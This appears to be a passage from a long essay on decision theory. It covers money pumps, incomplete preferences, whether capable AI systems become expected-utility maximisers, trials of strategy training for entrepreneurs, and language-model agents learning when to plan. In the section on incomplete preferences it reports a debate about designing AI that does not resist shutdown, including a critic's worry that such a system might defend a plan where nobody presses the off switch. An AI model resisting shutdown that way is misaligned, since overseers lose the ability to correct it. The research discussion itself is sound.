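The example of Ruth's colleges supports part of transitivity by showing what is wrong with cyclic preferences. A similar money pump works against people who violate independence. Suppose Ruth prefers a certain bursary of £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. She holds a ticket with a 25% chance of £3,000. She pays £1 to swap it for a ticket with a 25% chance of entering a second draw, which would give her an 80% chance of £4,000. Her overall chance of £4,000 is then 20%, which she prefers to her original ticket. If she wins the first draw, she faces an 80% chance of £4,000 and pays another £1 to have the certain £3,000 instead. She therefore ends up with what her original ticket would have given her, less £2 if she wins the first draw and £1 if she loses it.

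Nobody has found a pump of this kind for continuity. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's would like to be an electrician, but would stay in the office rather than accept any chance of a fatal shock. She would also rather be a safe electrician who is £1 poorer than stay in the office. She would therefore pay £1 to remove a chance of a fatal shock, whether that chance was 10% or one in a billion. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation", because she gets something she wants for her money and so has no guaranteed loss. He doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it. A system that counted infinite suffering as infinitely bad would behave in the same way. A swindler would still find it hard to profit, since the system could check whether the offer was the best use of its money.

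One could drop continuity, as some mathematical models of choice do, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Bales takes the second option seriously, but the reason for accepting the axiom is then convenience rather than the threat of loss.

Ruth might also foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade at all. Dougherty (2013) explains in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that defenders of intransitive preferences often give this reply, and he builds a more elaborate pump to get round it. Other philosophers have tried a version that doesn't unfold over time, but Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that parallel objections apply to that one too. Refusing to trade leaves Ruth's preferences circular, so it won't satisfy philosophers who think circular preferences are irrational in themselves. But it does keep her money safe, and the threat of losing money was supposed to force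 her to become a maximiser.

### Preferences with gaps

Of the axioms, limited agents are most likely to break completeness. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several reasons why someone may be unable to compare two options, including unclear properties, too little time and the amount of computation needed. Ruth's utility for steady work was vague, so the apprenticeship could be worth anything from 5.0 to 6.6 to her, and she couldn't rank it against the web-design course at 5.2. Adding a voucher worth 0.1 to her would raise the course to 5.3, but she still couldn't rank the two. If she had been indifferent between them, the voucher would have made her prefer the course.

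Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a *preferential gap*. Having to choose doesn't close the gap, because Ruth can choose arbitrarily without being indifferent. But the gap seems to expose her to a pump. She starts with the course and the voucher, and swaps them for the apprenticeship, which she doesn't think is worse. Then she swaps the apprenticeship for the course without the voucher, which she doesn't think is worse than the apprenticeship, and ends up losing the voucher for nothing.

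In this pump, unlike the college pump, her preferences permit each swap but don't require it. Thornley points out that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the course with the voucher, she would then keep the apprenticeship.

He also proves that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices. The policy could do so only if it ruled out an option X and left her with an option Y that she liked less. But X would have been ruled out for being worse than something she had turned down, so Y would be worse than that too. Every option at that stage would then be worse than something she could have had earlier, and she would have foreseen this and avoided reaching that stage.

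Writers on AI safety had often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from the axioms and don't mention exploitation. Dutch-book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose, but this restricts beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

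A critic replied in the comments with a short theorem showing that if an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no cycles. The theorem is valid, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. The two eventually agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left an assumption unstated. Without completeness, the threat of loss is still a reason to avoid cycles like the one in Ruth's preferences over colleges, but it supports much less than all four axioms.

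Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extended the defence to choices that involve chance. Under Petersen's rule, the agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless it strictly preferred another of the currently acceptable plans at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs require only that no cycle contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

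But does the agent then still have incomplete preferences in any useful sense? Once Ruth has given up the course and voucher for the apprenticeship, she will always refuse the course without the voucher, just as if she preferred the apprenticeship. Petersen compares her to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water. A critic answered that the agent's preferences still become complete, only at the beginning. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off. The critic worried that such a system might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then defend that plan.

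The critic is right that, from outside, Ruth's choices would look like those of a maximiser who values steady work at 7. However, she didn't have to discover that number or calculate with it, which matters a great deal to an agent with little time. Petersen also showed that, under certain assumptions, the gaps never close completely, even if unexpected options turn up. If Ruth's options fell into two groups, trades and design, and she could rank them only within each group, there would always be at least two options between which her choice stayed open.

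An agent with gaps in its preferences still needs a way to choose between gambles, and the threat of exploitation doesn't supply one. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds a place on the apprenticeship and which holds a place on the course. The left-hand envelope also contains the voucher. Both give Ruth the same chance of each place, so the left-hand one seems clearly better. But however the coin lands, she won't prefer its contents to those of the right-hand envelope, because the voucher is too small to settle her choice between the apprenticeship and the course. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should prefer the left-hand envelope. This seems right, but taking the right-hand envelope wouldn't guarantee her a loss by her own standards.

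Independence is also harder to defend when preferences are incomplete. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences that satisfy independence must violate another plausible principle, which is that one should prefer one gamble to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The paper favours giving up independence instead.

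### Would a capable agent make itself unexploitable?

Bales gives less weight than Thornley to gaps in an agent's preferences. He wants to predict what AI systems will do, so he treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and he suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works in that setting. He mainly doubts the second premise, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation.

The case for this premise is that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, the market will favour the most capable ones, and AI will help to improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove exploitability. Bales accepts that they will have some effect, but notes that competition hasn't removed exploitable preferences elsewhere. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce the same kind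 of cycle as Ruth's rule for colleges. If each of her three points were a director with one vote, the board would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Presumably the losses are small, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh them.

Bales also cites findings that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One possible reason is that a more intelligent agent notices more differences between options, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. These considerations are, as he says, "handwavey", because a board is not a single mind and the animals faced simpler choices. His comparison of benefits and drawbacks is more persuasive.

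Someone could pump money from Ruth only if they knew her preferences, wanted to exploit them and controlled the college places. Few people are in that position, and a swindler who was could instead lie to her about the pass rates, which would work just as well if her preferences were consistent. Suppose she has one chance in a hundred of meeting someone who could take £300 from her before she noticed. Protection against this is worth £3 to her on average, so she shouldn't spend a month examining her preferences to get it.

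An agent can also lose money without an exploiter. If Ruth saw advertisements for the three colleges in the wrong order, she might pay for all three transfers even if nobody planned it. As Bales notes, this risk gives an agent a reason to be consistent in the situations it is likely to meet, but not in every situation an opponent could devise.

Full consistency takes a lot of work. If Ruth compared a hundred courses in pairs, any of 161,700 sets of three could contain a cycle. She could avoid cycles by giving each college a single score. Adding up the ranks in her table gives 6 for each of them, so she would be indifferent and wouldn't pay to move. But to be consistent about gambles as well, she would need a utility for every outcome and a probability for every event that affects it. Bales cites arguments that no realistic system can do this if it describes the world in fine detail, or even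 behave as if it had. He thinks a system could still approximate a maximiser with effort, but that developers might do better to spend that effort on teaching it about the stock market.

### A cheaper protection

A limited agent may be able to get most of the benefit by remembering what it has already traded away. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), a forum post, mentions a rule against taking any action that would complete a losing series of trades. If Ruth reads this narrowly, she refuses only to pay for something she has already had. Thornley's policy is stricter, and the two would work out differently for her colleges:

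| Ruth's rule | What she does | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Makes all three moves | At A, £3 poorer |
| Never pay to return to something given up | Refuses the third move | At B, £2 poorer |
| Never take anything worse than an option given up | Refuses the second move | At C, £1 poorer |

The narrow rule stops the pump but doesn't prevent the loss. Ruth prefers A to B, so she would have been better off staying at A and keeping her £2. Under the stricter rule she ends up at C, which she prefers to A even after paying £1, but to stop there she must turn down B, which she prefers to C. Thornley's guarantee that she need never act against her preferences doesn't apply, because it assumes that her strict preferences don't go in a circle.

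Both rules require her to remember past choices, but neither requires utilities or probabilities. They fail if she forgets what she has given up, which is a real danger over several years. Her commitment to her plan helps because she ignores most offers to move.

### Consistent about what?

Bales rejects the third premise because any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. Take an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. We can say that it values having a banana after the first swap, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third, and that it got what it wanted each time. Ruth's three transfers can be described the same way if being at A in December counts as a different outcome from being at A in September.

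This also undermines the money pump itself. Ruth has lost £3 for nothing only if we have already assumed that the two stays at A are the same to her. The theory predicts nothing unless we know roughly what the agent cares about, and Bales suggests that this knowledge may be more informative than the theory. He concludes that the argument fails as it stands, but that a weaker version may survive, on which the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems some way towards behaving like maximisers, especially in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. He recommends using expected utility as one model among several.

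An agent can maximise expected utility perfectly without being ambitious. The 2026 forum post describes a trading system that copies a profit-maximiser whenever the profitable action is legal, and otherwise makes no trade. This system maximises a utility function that gives 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it, so it is a consistent maximiser that never breaks the law for profit. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves can play superbly without trying to hack its opponent's computer.

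In a written dialogue in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky, in effect, why maximisers dominate so much thinking about agency. Yudkowsky thought that a person would come to appreciate expected utility theory by working through a few dozen cases of agents that seem to violate it and finding out how to pump money from each. Ngo asked instead what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory. He said he was unsure whether it was deep or shallow, and that deep theories tend to give insight in unexpected places, as probability theory did with the central limit theorem.

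Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions look like common sense because they are so basic. People want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. For example, if a regulation blocks one way of making money, people will look for another. He added that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, so a demand for new predictions may be impossible to meet.

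These observations are true, but they don't favour maximising over its rivals. Ruth wants some things more than others even though her preferences have gaps, and a satisficer that lost its usual source of income would also look for a new one. So Ngo's doubt stands as far as the exact theory is concerned, though Yudkowsky has a good case that capable agents weigh outcomes in some way. Other defenders argue for studying maximisers on more practical grounds, because researchers have few well-developed models of weaker kinds of goal-seeking.

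They also argue that inconsistency won't last, because an AI system that can rewrite its own code or train its successor could find and remove its inconsistencies. Bales is not convinced that we should expect this. Suppose a system has the same circular preferences as Ruth and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to move from C to A, but the original system prefers C to A, so by its own standards it has built something that pays to make things worse. The original system might do better to keep its circular preferences and remember which options it has already given up.

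## Do people gain from becoming more strategic?

If Ruth keeps to her plan, checks her assumptions and notices when to reconsider, she will be doing most of what Anna Salamon recommended. This takes effort, and we can't tell from theory alone whether she will be better off than a classmate who just turns up and does the work.

Salamon thought people could gain a great deal from becoming more strategic. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, she wrote that she knew people far more strategic than herself and could see clear ways to become far more strategic than they were. Some of the gains looked easy to get. Many people who type for hours a day still use two fingers and have never tried a typing tutor. Others spend their Saturdays "enjoying themselves" without tracking which activities they enjoy.

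The following year, Luke Muehlhauser promised much more, writing that even a little agency would have "some lasting historical impact". His examples were Benjamin Franklin, Theodore Roosevelt, Bill Clinton and the self-help author Tim Ferriss. He imagined a true agent improving its health, learning to sell and persuade, and going on to influence whole nations. The idea has recently become popular again. In *Can You Just Do Things?*, an interview about her forthcoming book, Cate Hall defines agency as noticing the freedom that life offers and acting on it.

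### What Muehlhauser's readers objected to

One reader called Muehlhauser's list of powers wishful thinking, arguing that reaching the top takes expertise in a particular field and a willingness to lie, cheat and use people. Muehlhauser denied that success requires lying. He agreed about expertise, but replied that people can acquire it through practice, as an agent would. This is a fair answer, but it makes agency look less powerful, because Ruth will become a good electrician mainly by wiring a lot of buildings. Being strategic will only help her choose what to practise and keep at it.

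Another reader pointed out that successful people probably underestimate how much luck they needed. Muehlhauser's four examples can't show how much luck mattered, because all four people succeeded. To find out whether agency caused their success, one would also have to count the people who were just as determined and failed.

Other readers defended habit and intuition. One found constant choices exhausting and preferred to choose habits. Having decided once not to eat out and to swim several times a week, this reader hardly had to think about either again. Bratman's theory of plans recommends much the same, so the objection applies only to agency that involves constant deliberation. Another reader argued that fashion, body language and persuasion depend entirely on intuition, and that people with less of it find them much harder to learn. Muehlhauser replied that deliberate effort can still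 improve these skills a great deal. He added that he had never claimed it would help everyone, and that he was about to publish a post on when intuitions are useful.

A reader who came back to the post later thought it promised too much. This reader guessed that for every person it inspired, ten would be slightly harmed by having one more standard they couldn't meet. Neither the reader nor Muehlhauser had any figures. Another commenter asked how big the effect was, how much of the advice people managed to put into practice, and whether there was any good data.

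### Training in agency as such

The most direct test would be to train people in general strategic habits and see how their lives change. Salamon's organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), has run such workshops. A participant's account, *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, describes a 2015 survey of 135 people before and after they attended. They reported significant improvements in many areas, including well-being and satisfaction with their work.

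This is weak evidence, because the survey compared people only with their earlier selves. People often sign up for a workshop when they are dissatisfied, and some would have felt better later anyway. Anyone who has given up several days for a course also has a motive to believe it worked.

Salamon became less optimistic. In a 2025 post, *Comment reply*, she wrote that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with difficult problems. Her best guess was that it had run into obstacles much like those facing other self-help movements. CFAR nevertheless held a main workshop in November 2025, its first since 2022, to test a new format.

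In May 2026, the forum writer chrislakin extended Salamon's list to self-improvement. People don't automatically copy someone who has already solved their problem, avoid coaches who keep no record of lasting results, or check months later whether anything has changed. Someone could therefore spend years trying to become more strategic without doing any of these things. Economists who study training for small businesses have checked its results more carefully.

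### Personal initiative in Togo

*Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial with 1,500 business owners in Lomé, the capital of Togo. The owners were 41 years old on average and had nine years of schooling. Most ran tiny firms, such as food stalls, hairdressers and workshops, and half made less than $84 a month in profit.

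The researchers grouped the owners in threes by sex, line of business and profits, and then assigned the members of each group at random:

- 500 owners received no training.
- 500 received an invitation to a standard business course, which taught accounting, marketing, managing staff and how to register a firm.
- 500 received an invitation to a course in *personal initiative*, which psychologists define as a self-starting, persistent and forward-looking frame of mind. Owners practised setting goals, planning, using feedback, spotting opportunities and getting round obstacles.

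The personal-initiative course covers much of Salamon's list. Both courses took 36 hours over four weeks, and a trainer then visited each business for three hours a month for four months.

Over the next two and a half years, owners in the personal-initiative group made 30% more profit than those without training, or about $60 more a month. Owners in the standard group made 11% more than those without training. That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two courses was. These figures cover everyone the researchers invited, including the 16% who never came. If the invitation had no effect on them, the owners who attended gained about $71 a month.

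Luck probably doesn't explain the gain, because owners were randomly assigned to groups of 500, and good and bad luck should mostly even out between groups that large. Owners in the personal-initiative group also earned more than those in the other groups at every level of profit, so the gain didn't come only from a few very successful owners. However, neither course made firms more likely to survive.

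Campos and colleagues also measured what the owners did differently. Those who took the standard course used more of the recommended business practices, such as keeping accounts. The personal-initiative group improved almost as much overall on these practices, though their course hadn't concentrated on them. Their gain on a measure of initiative was almost twice the standard group's, and they launched more new products. These products were more often the owner's own idea and new to the neighbourhood, whereas many small firms in poor countries sell the same things as everyone around them.

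The course cost $756 per person invited, so the added profits took about a year to cover it. Owners paid only $10 and gave up some of their time. If an owner making the average monthly profit of $199 worked 200 hours a month, her 48 hours with the trainers were worth about $48, and the added profits would have covered her time and fee within a month. But firms in the personal-initiative group used more labour without using more paid workers, so the course may have led owners or their relatives to work more. Part of the extra profit would then be payment for that work.

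All the firms were in one city, so trained owners may have taken customers from untrained ones, which would make the course look more effective than it was. This is less likely where the trained owners sold something that nobody else nearby was selling.

### Seven years later

Most studies of business training stop after a year or two. Campos, Frese and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success*, went back to the same owners after seven years and interviewed 1,250 of them. The table shows how much more the personal-initiative group earned each month than the group without training, in 2021 dollars and counting all the businesses that each owner ran:

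| | First two years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $64 | $91 |
| Men | $65 | $148 |
| Women | $61 | $39 (not statistically significant) |

The average gain of $91 is 52% of what the untrained owners earned. The untrained owners were harder to trace than the trained ones, but the owners who couldn't be found seem to have been less successful, so the true gain is probably a little larger. The standard course still had no significant effect.

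Few self-help programmes have been followed for this long, and the average result is impressive. The difference between men and women falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so some of it may be chance. If it is real, it complicates the case for agency, because after seven years the course had raised men's and women's scores for initiative by almost the same amount, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The women had kept the habits the course taught but no longer clearly earned more from them.

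The men had reinvested. Their machinery, vehicles and other capital were worth about $3,600 more than untrained men's, and they had grown more confident in their ability to run a business. The women had built up much less. Campos and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference. The women didn't seem to have moved their money and ideas into relatives' businesses, and those with children or elderly people to look after had gained about as much as the rest. The researchers had no data on household spending, so they couldn't tell whether women had spent their early profits on school fees or medicine, which might have been an excellent use of the money.

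The kinds of business they ran may explain this. Most of the women were traders, usually selling food or clothes, and most of the men worked in manufacturing, construction or repairs. A carpenter with initiative can buy a better saw and take on bigger jobs, but a woman with a market stall may have nothing comparable to buy, however alert she is to opportunities. Because men and women hardly ever worked in the same trades, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the trade from the effect of being a woman.

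Of the training studies described here that had a proper comparison group, the Togo trial comes closest to testing general agency. It supports Salamon's view that people can learn to be more strategic, and that some benefit a lot. It supports Muehlhauser less, because an extra $91 a month matters a great deal in Lomé but is not lasting historical impact. The owners had applied for help with businesses they already ran, so the trial can't show what the course would do for someone like Ruth, who was still choosing an occupation.

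### Testing business ideas like a scientist

Salamon's would-be comedian watched cartoons for years without checking whether they made him any funnier. Several research teams have taught entrepreneurs to do this kind of checking. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* describes a trial in which 116 Italian start-ups each had ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The trainers taught one group to predict how their idea would perform and test those predictions rigorously, and let the other group follow their intuitions. Over about a year, the start-ups taught to test their predictions performed better and switched to a different idea more often.

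*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials, bringing the total to 759 firms. In all four trials, both groups had the same instructors, tools and number of sessions. For example, everyone learned to describe a business on a one-page chart with boxes for things like customers, costs and revenue. The scientific group also had to explain why the parts of the business should work together, turn that explanation into hypotheses and find a way to test them.

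One participant in London sold consumer electronics. He theorised that customers know little about technology and just want their problem solved, so he should advertise solutions instead of products. He tried this by advertising some of his memory cards as right for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised in the ordinary way. Memory cards eventually made up a third of his business.

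The table shows the effect of the scientific training compared with the ordinary training:

| Trial | Firms | Change in the chance of dropping the idea | Change in revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

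The best-supported result is that entrepreneurs with scientific training were more likely to drop their projects, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier. About a third of all the entrepreneurs gave up their project during the study. The training also made them 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change of direction, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. It had no clear effect on the average number of changes, so the larger sample didn't confirm the original finding that trained entrepreneurs switch more often.

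Camuffo and colleagues explain these results by two effects of the training. Entrepreneurs with a theory can rank their ideas beforehand and start with the best, so if one or two fail, the rest are unlikely to be worth trying. They also become more aware of how they could be wrong, and demand a higher chance of success before they commit. For example, an entrepreneur might give her current idea a 40% chance of success and expect the next one to have a 50% chance. She will switch to the next idea if she needs 45% to commit, but drop the project if the training raises her threshold to 55%.

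Whether a founder gains from dropping a project depends on what it would have become, which nobody could observe. Founders tend to be overconfident, so Camuffo and colleagues reasonably assume that most of the abandoned ideas were worth abandoning. The revenue figures give this assumption some support, because the scientific group earned more on average even though more of its members had dropped their projects.

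However, the revenue figures are uncertain. The effect on revenue was positive in all four trials but statistically significant on its own only in Turin. Many firms earned nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million, so a few successes could strongly affect the average. The study also lasted at most 16 months, and higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit.

These trials isolate a way of thinking better than the Togo trial does, because both groups had the same amount of attention from the same teachers. But that way of thinking is narrower, and corresponds to the items on Salamon's list about gathering information and testing different approaches. The training also changed it only modestly. Interviewers scored how much each entrepreneur relied on theories and tests, from 0 to 5, and the training raised the score by about 0.3.

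The method also depends on being able to run tests that take little time or money. A shopkeeper can advertise memory cards in two ways and count the sales within weeks. Ruth could have spent a day with a working electrician before she enrolled to find out whether she could stand the work, but she had no quick way to learn how she would feel about it after ten years.

### If-then plans

Some of Muehlhauser's readers doubted that people could keep making so many deliberate choices. Psychologists have tested a technique that requires very few, the *implementation intention*, in which a person decides in advance what she will do at a particular moment. Ruth already intends to keep up with her coursework, and she might add, "If I have finished supper on a Wednesday, then I will open the wiring manual." She then doesn't have to decide again on Wednesday.

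Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, combined 642 tests of such plans. They found benefits for what people did, thought and felt. The plans worked better if people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal.

The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions* gives the average effect of making such a plan as 0.36 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the typical person with a plan did better than about 64% of those without one. For changes in behaviour alone, the effect was 0.27, or about 61%. An earlier review of 94 tests found an average of 0.65, so the technique now looks less effective.

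The effect may be weaker still. Researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't, so averages of published studies tend to be too high. One method of correcting for this left the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35, but another cut it to 0.15. At 0.15, the typical planner would do better than only 56% of the others. The two methods rest on different assumptions about which studies are missing, and the gap between their results is a good reason not to promise anyone a large benefit.

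An if-then plan takes only a moment to make, so even a small benefit can make it worthwhile. If the plan gets Ruth to open the manual on two extra Wednesdays a year, the benefit outweighs the effort of making it. This is a very small-scale example of how Horvitz assesses the value of computation.

But the technique is a single skill, and people use it only after they have chosen a goal and a way to pursue it. The would-be comedian could plan that if it is eight o'clock, he will put on another episode of *Garfield*. He would probably watch more cartoons, but he would be no closer to making a living from comedy. The 642 tests are therefore good evidence that planning helps people do what they intend, but they provide little evidence about whether people intend the right things.

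### When planning earns more than habit

The claim that habit is often useful is easier to test in a game where researchers can calculate how much more a player earns by planning. Psychologists have long used one called the two-step task. On each round, a player first chooses between two options. One leads to state B 70% of the time and state C 30% of the time, and the other has the reverse odds. In whichever state she reaches, she chooses between two more options, each with some chance of a cash reward. Those chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so she has to keep learning.

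A player can go by habit and repeat whatever she did before her last win, or she can plan, using what she knows about where each first choice tends to lead. These strategies lead to different choices when she wins after her first choice takes her somewhere unusual. Suppose she makes the choice that usually leads to B, lands in C by chance and wins there. A player going by habit would make the same first choice again, while a planner would switch, because the other option is more likely to take her back to C.

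Real players mix planning and habit. Most researchers assumed that planning took more effort but earned more money. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, tested whether it earned more by simulating players with eleven mixtures of the two, from all habit to all planning. They varied how fast the players learned and how consistently they chose, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Planning earned practically nothing extra under any of these conditions. The result was the same in a second version of the game, and in a third, planning earned slightly more, but only for some kinds of player.

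Some arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose the best option in state B wins 60% of the time and the best in state C wins 50%. A player who heads for B wins with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and one who heads for C wins with probability 0.53. A player who knew the odds and headed for B every time would win only about four more rewards in 200 rounds than one who made her first choice by tossing a coin. In reality, players have to estimate the odds from a few wins and losses while the odds keep changing, so a careful plan is often based on inaccurate estimates.

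Kool and colleagues then designed a new version of the game in which planning did earn more. Its players relied more on planning than players of the original, though nobody told them to. A later paper, *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, also says the original game lacked an incentive to plan, and uses data from a newer version with a stronger incentive.

These experiments suggest that people already plan more when planning earns them more, although the new game may also have made planning easier. Some of what Muehlhauser saw as a failure of agency might therefore be a sensible way to save effort. Nobody trained the players, so the experiments don't show that people can become more strategic.

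But a player in the laboratory plays many rounds and learns after each one whether she has won. Ruth may choose an occupation only twice in her life, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out, so she has little chance to learn how much planning such a decision deserves.

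## Do AI agents gain from planning more?

Researchers can have an AI agent play the same game hundreds of times and set exactly how often it plans. They can therefore measure how much the agent gains from planning much more precisely than anyone could for Ruth or the business owners of Lomé.

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. By itself, the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent puts the model inside a continuing loop, as Foster (2026) explains in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model its goal, a description of the current situation and a record of what has happened so far. The model may write out reasoning or a plan before naming an action, such as running a command or moving north. The software carries out the action, adds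 the result to the record and repeats the loop. Plans take up *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models read and write, and every token takes time and computing power.

### What a new plan is worth

Many agents reason in writing before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, asked whether they should. They define the *planning advantage* as the improvement an agent can expect from replacing its current plan with a new one:

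$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t)=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[V(c_t,p_t)-V(c_t,p_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the information the agent has at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is its current plan and $p_t$ is the plan it would write now. $V$ is the reward it can expect from then on if it follows the plan in question. The agent should write a new plan only if the advantage is greater than the cost, which has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}}=C_{\text{tokens}}+C_{\text{latency}}+C_{\text{noise}}$$

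The token cost grows with the length of the plan. The latency cost is what the agent loses because the world changes while it plans. This was practically zero in these experiments because the games wait for each move. The noise cost is the harm from changing plans too often. Paglieri and colleagues model it as $k\,f\,(1-\bar Q)$, where $k$ is a constant, $f$ is how often the agent plans and $\bar Q$ is the average quality of its plans. An agent that plans every step with an average quality of 0.6 has a noise cost of $0.4k$. It could reduce this to $0.1k$ by planning every fourth step or by raising its average plan quality to 0.9.

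The planning advantage resembles the value of computation, but it can be negative even if tokens are free. Suppose the current plan is worth 0.5, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 0.6 or 0.3. An agent that could tell which plan was better would keep the better one and expect 0.55. But an agent that always follows its latest plan expects only 0.45, so it would do better to keep its current plan than to make a new one.

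The agents in the experiments didn't calculate any of these quantities. Paglieri and colleagues didn't measure the noise cost separately, but they expected it to lower scores.

### Planning too little and too much

They tested this in two games. In the first, which they built themselves, the agent moves through a network of points towards a target but can see only the connections near it, so it often runs into dead ends. The second, Crafter, is a simpler game similar to Minecraft. The agent has to find food, fight off creatures, and gather materials to make tools, and its score depends on how many of 22 achievements it unlocks.

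Paglieri and colleagues ran the language model Llama 3.3 70B 100 times in each game at each of several planning intervals. It did best in both games when it planned at some steps but not every step. In Crafter, it scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. In the network game, the agent that planned at every step returned most often to the point it had just left. Agents that never planned also did this often, because they had no plan to keep them on course.

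The gains in Crafter were modest for the number of tokens used. Planning every four steps took about 20 times as many tokens as never planning, and planning at every step took about 70 times as many. Whether an extra 0.036 in score is worth 11,000 tokens depends on what the tokens cost and what the score is for.

The best planning interval also varied between models. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B got much worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, did best in the network game when it planned once or not at all, probably because the game was too easy to require a plan. It did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with markers it had learned for its own reasoning. Planning at every step was usually a mistake, but planning less often wasn't always better than not planning at all.

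Paglieri and colleagues tried letting agents decide when to plan, using instructions such as "plan only when necessary", but the models couldn't follow these consistently and often planned either at every step or not at all.

### Training an agent to choose when to plan

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to make this choice. First, the larger model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning every 2 to 12 steps, and the small model learned to imitate it. The small model then practised Crafter through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. For comparison, one agent learned from the same games with the plans removed, and others skipped imitation and started with reinforcement learning.

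| Agent | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, practice only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, practice only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, examples and practice | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, examples and practice | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

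The trained 8B agent scored slightly higher than the best 70B agent and wrote 85% fewer tokens. But the 8B model had practised Crafter and the 70B model hadn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. A better comparison is between the two 8B agents that had both examples and practice. The one that could plan scored 0.387, and the other scored 0.298.

An agent that was free to plan but had seen no examples of useful plans wrote more than 10,000 tokens and scored lower than one that never planned. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that this model couldn't learn to plan well through practice alone and needed to see such examples first.

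As it practised, the successful agent planned less often and more briefly. Another language model judged that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. This resembles the combination of commitment and override that Pollack tested in Tileworld, but the remaining 39% of plans fell into neither group. Agents penalised during training for every planning token planned less and scored about as well. They may have learned to do some of the planning as part of choosing actions, in which case written plans matter most while an agent is still learning.

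### Reasoning about what to do next

An agent rebuilding a piece of software faces larger choices than whether to revise its plan. It may have several half-finished versions, and must decide which to trust, which to repair and when to stop. In September 2026, researchers at Meta published a system that treats these choices as a task of their own. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, divide an agent into workers, which do the task, and a controller, which decides what they should do. The controller repeats a cycle of four stages:

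1. *Assess*: it reads the workers' latest results and updates a short summary of the run.
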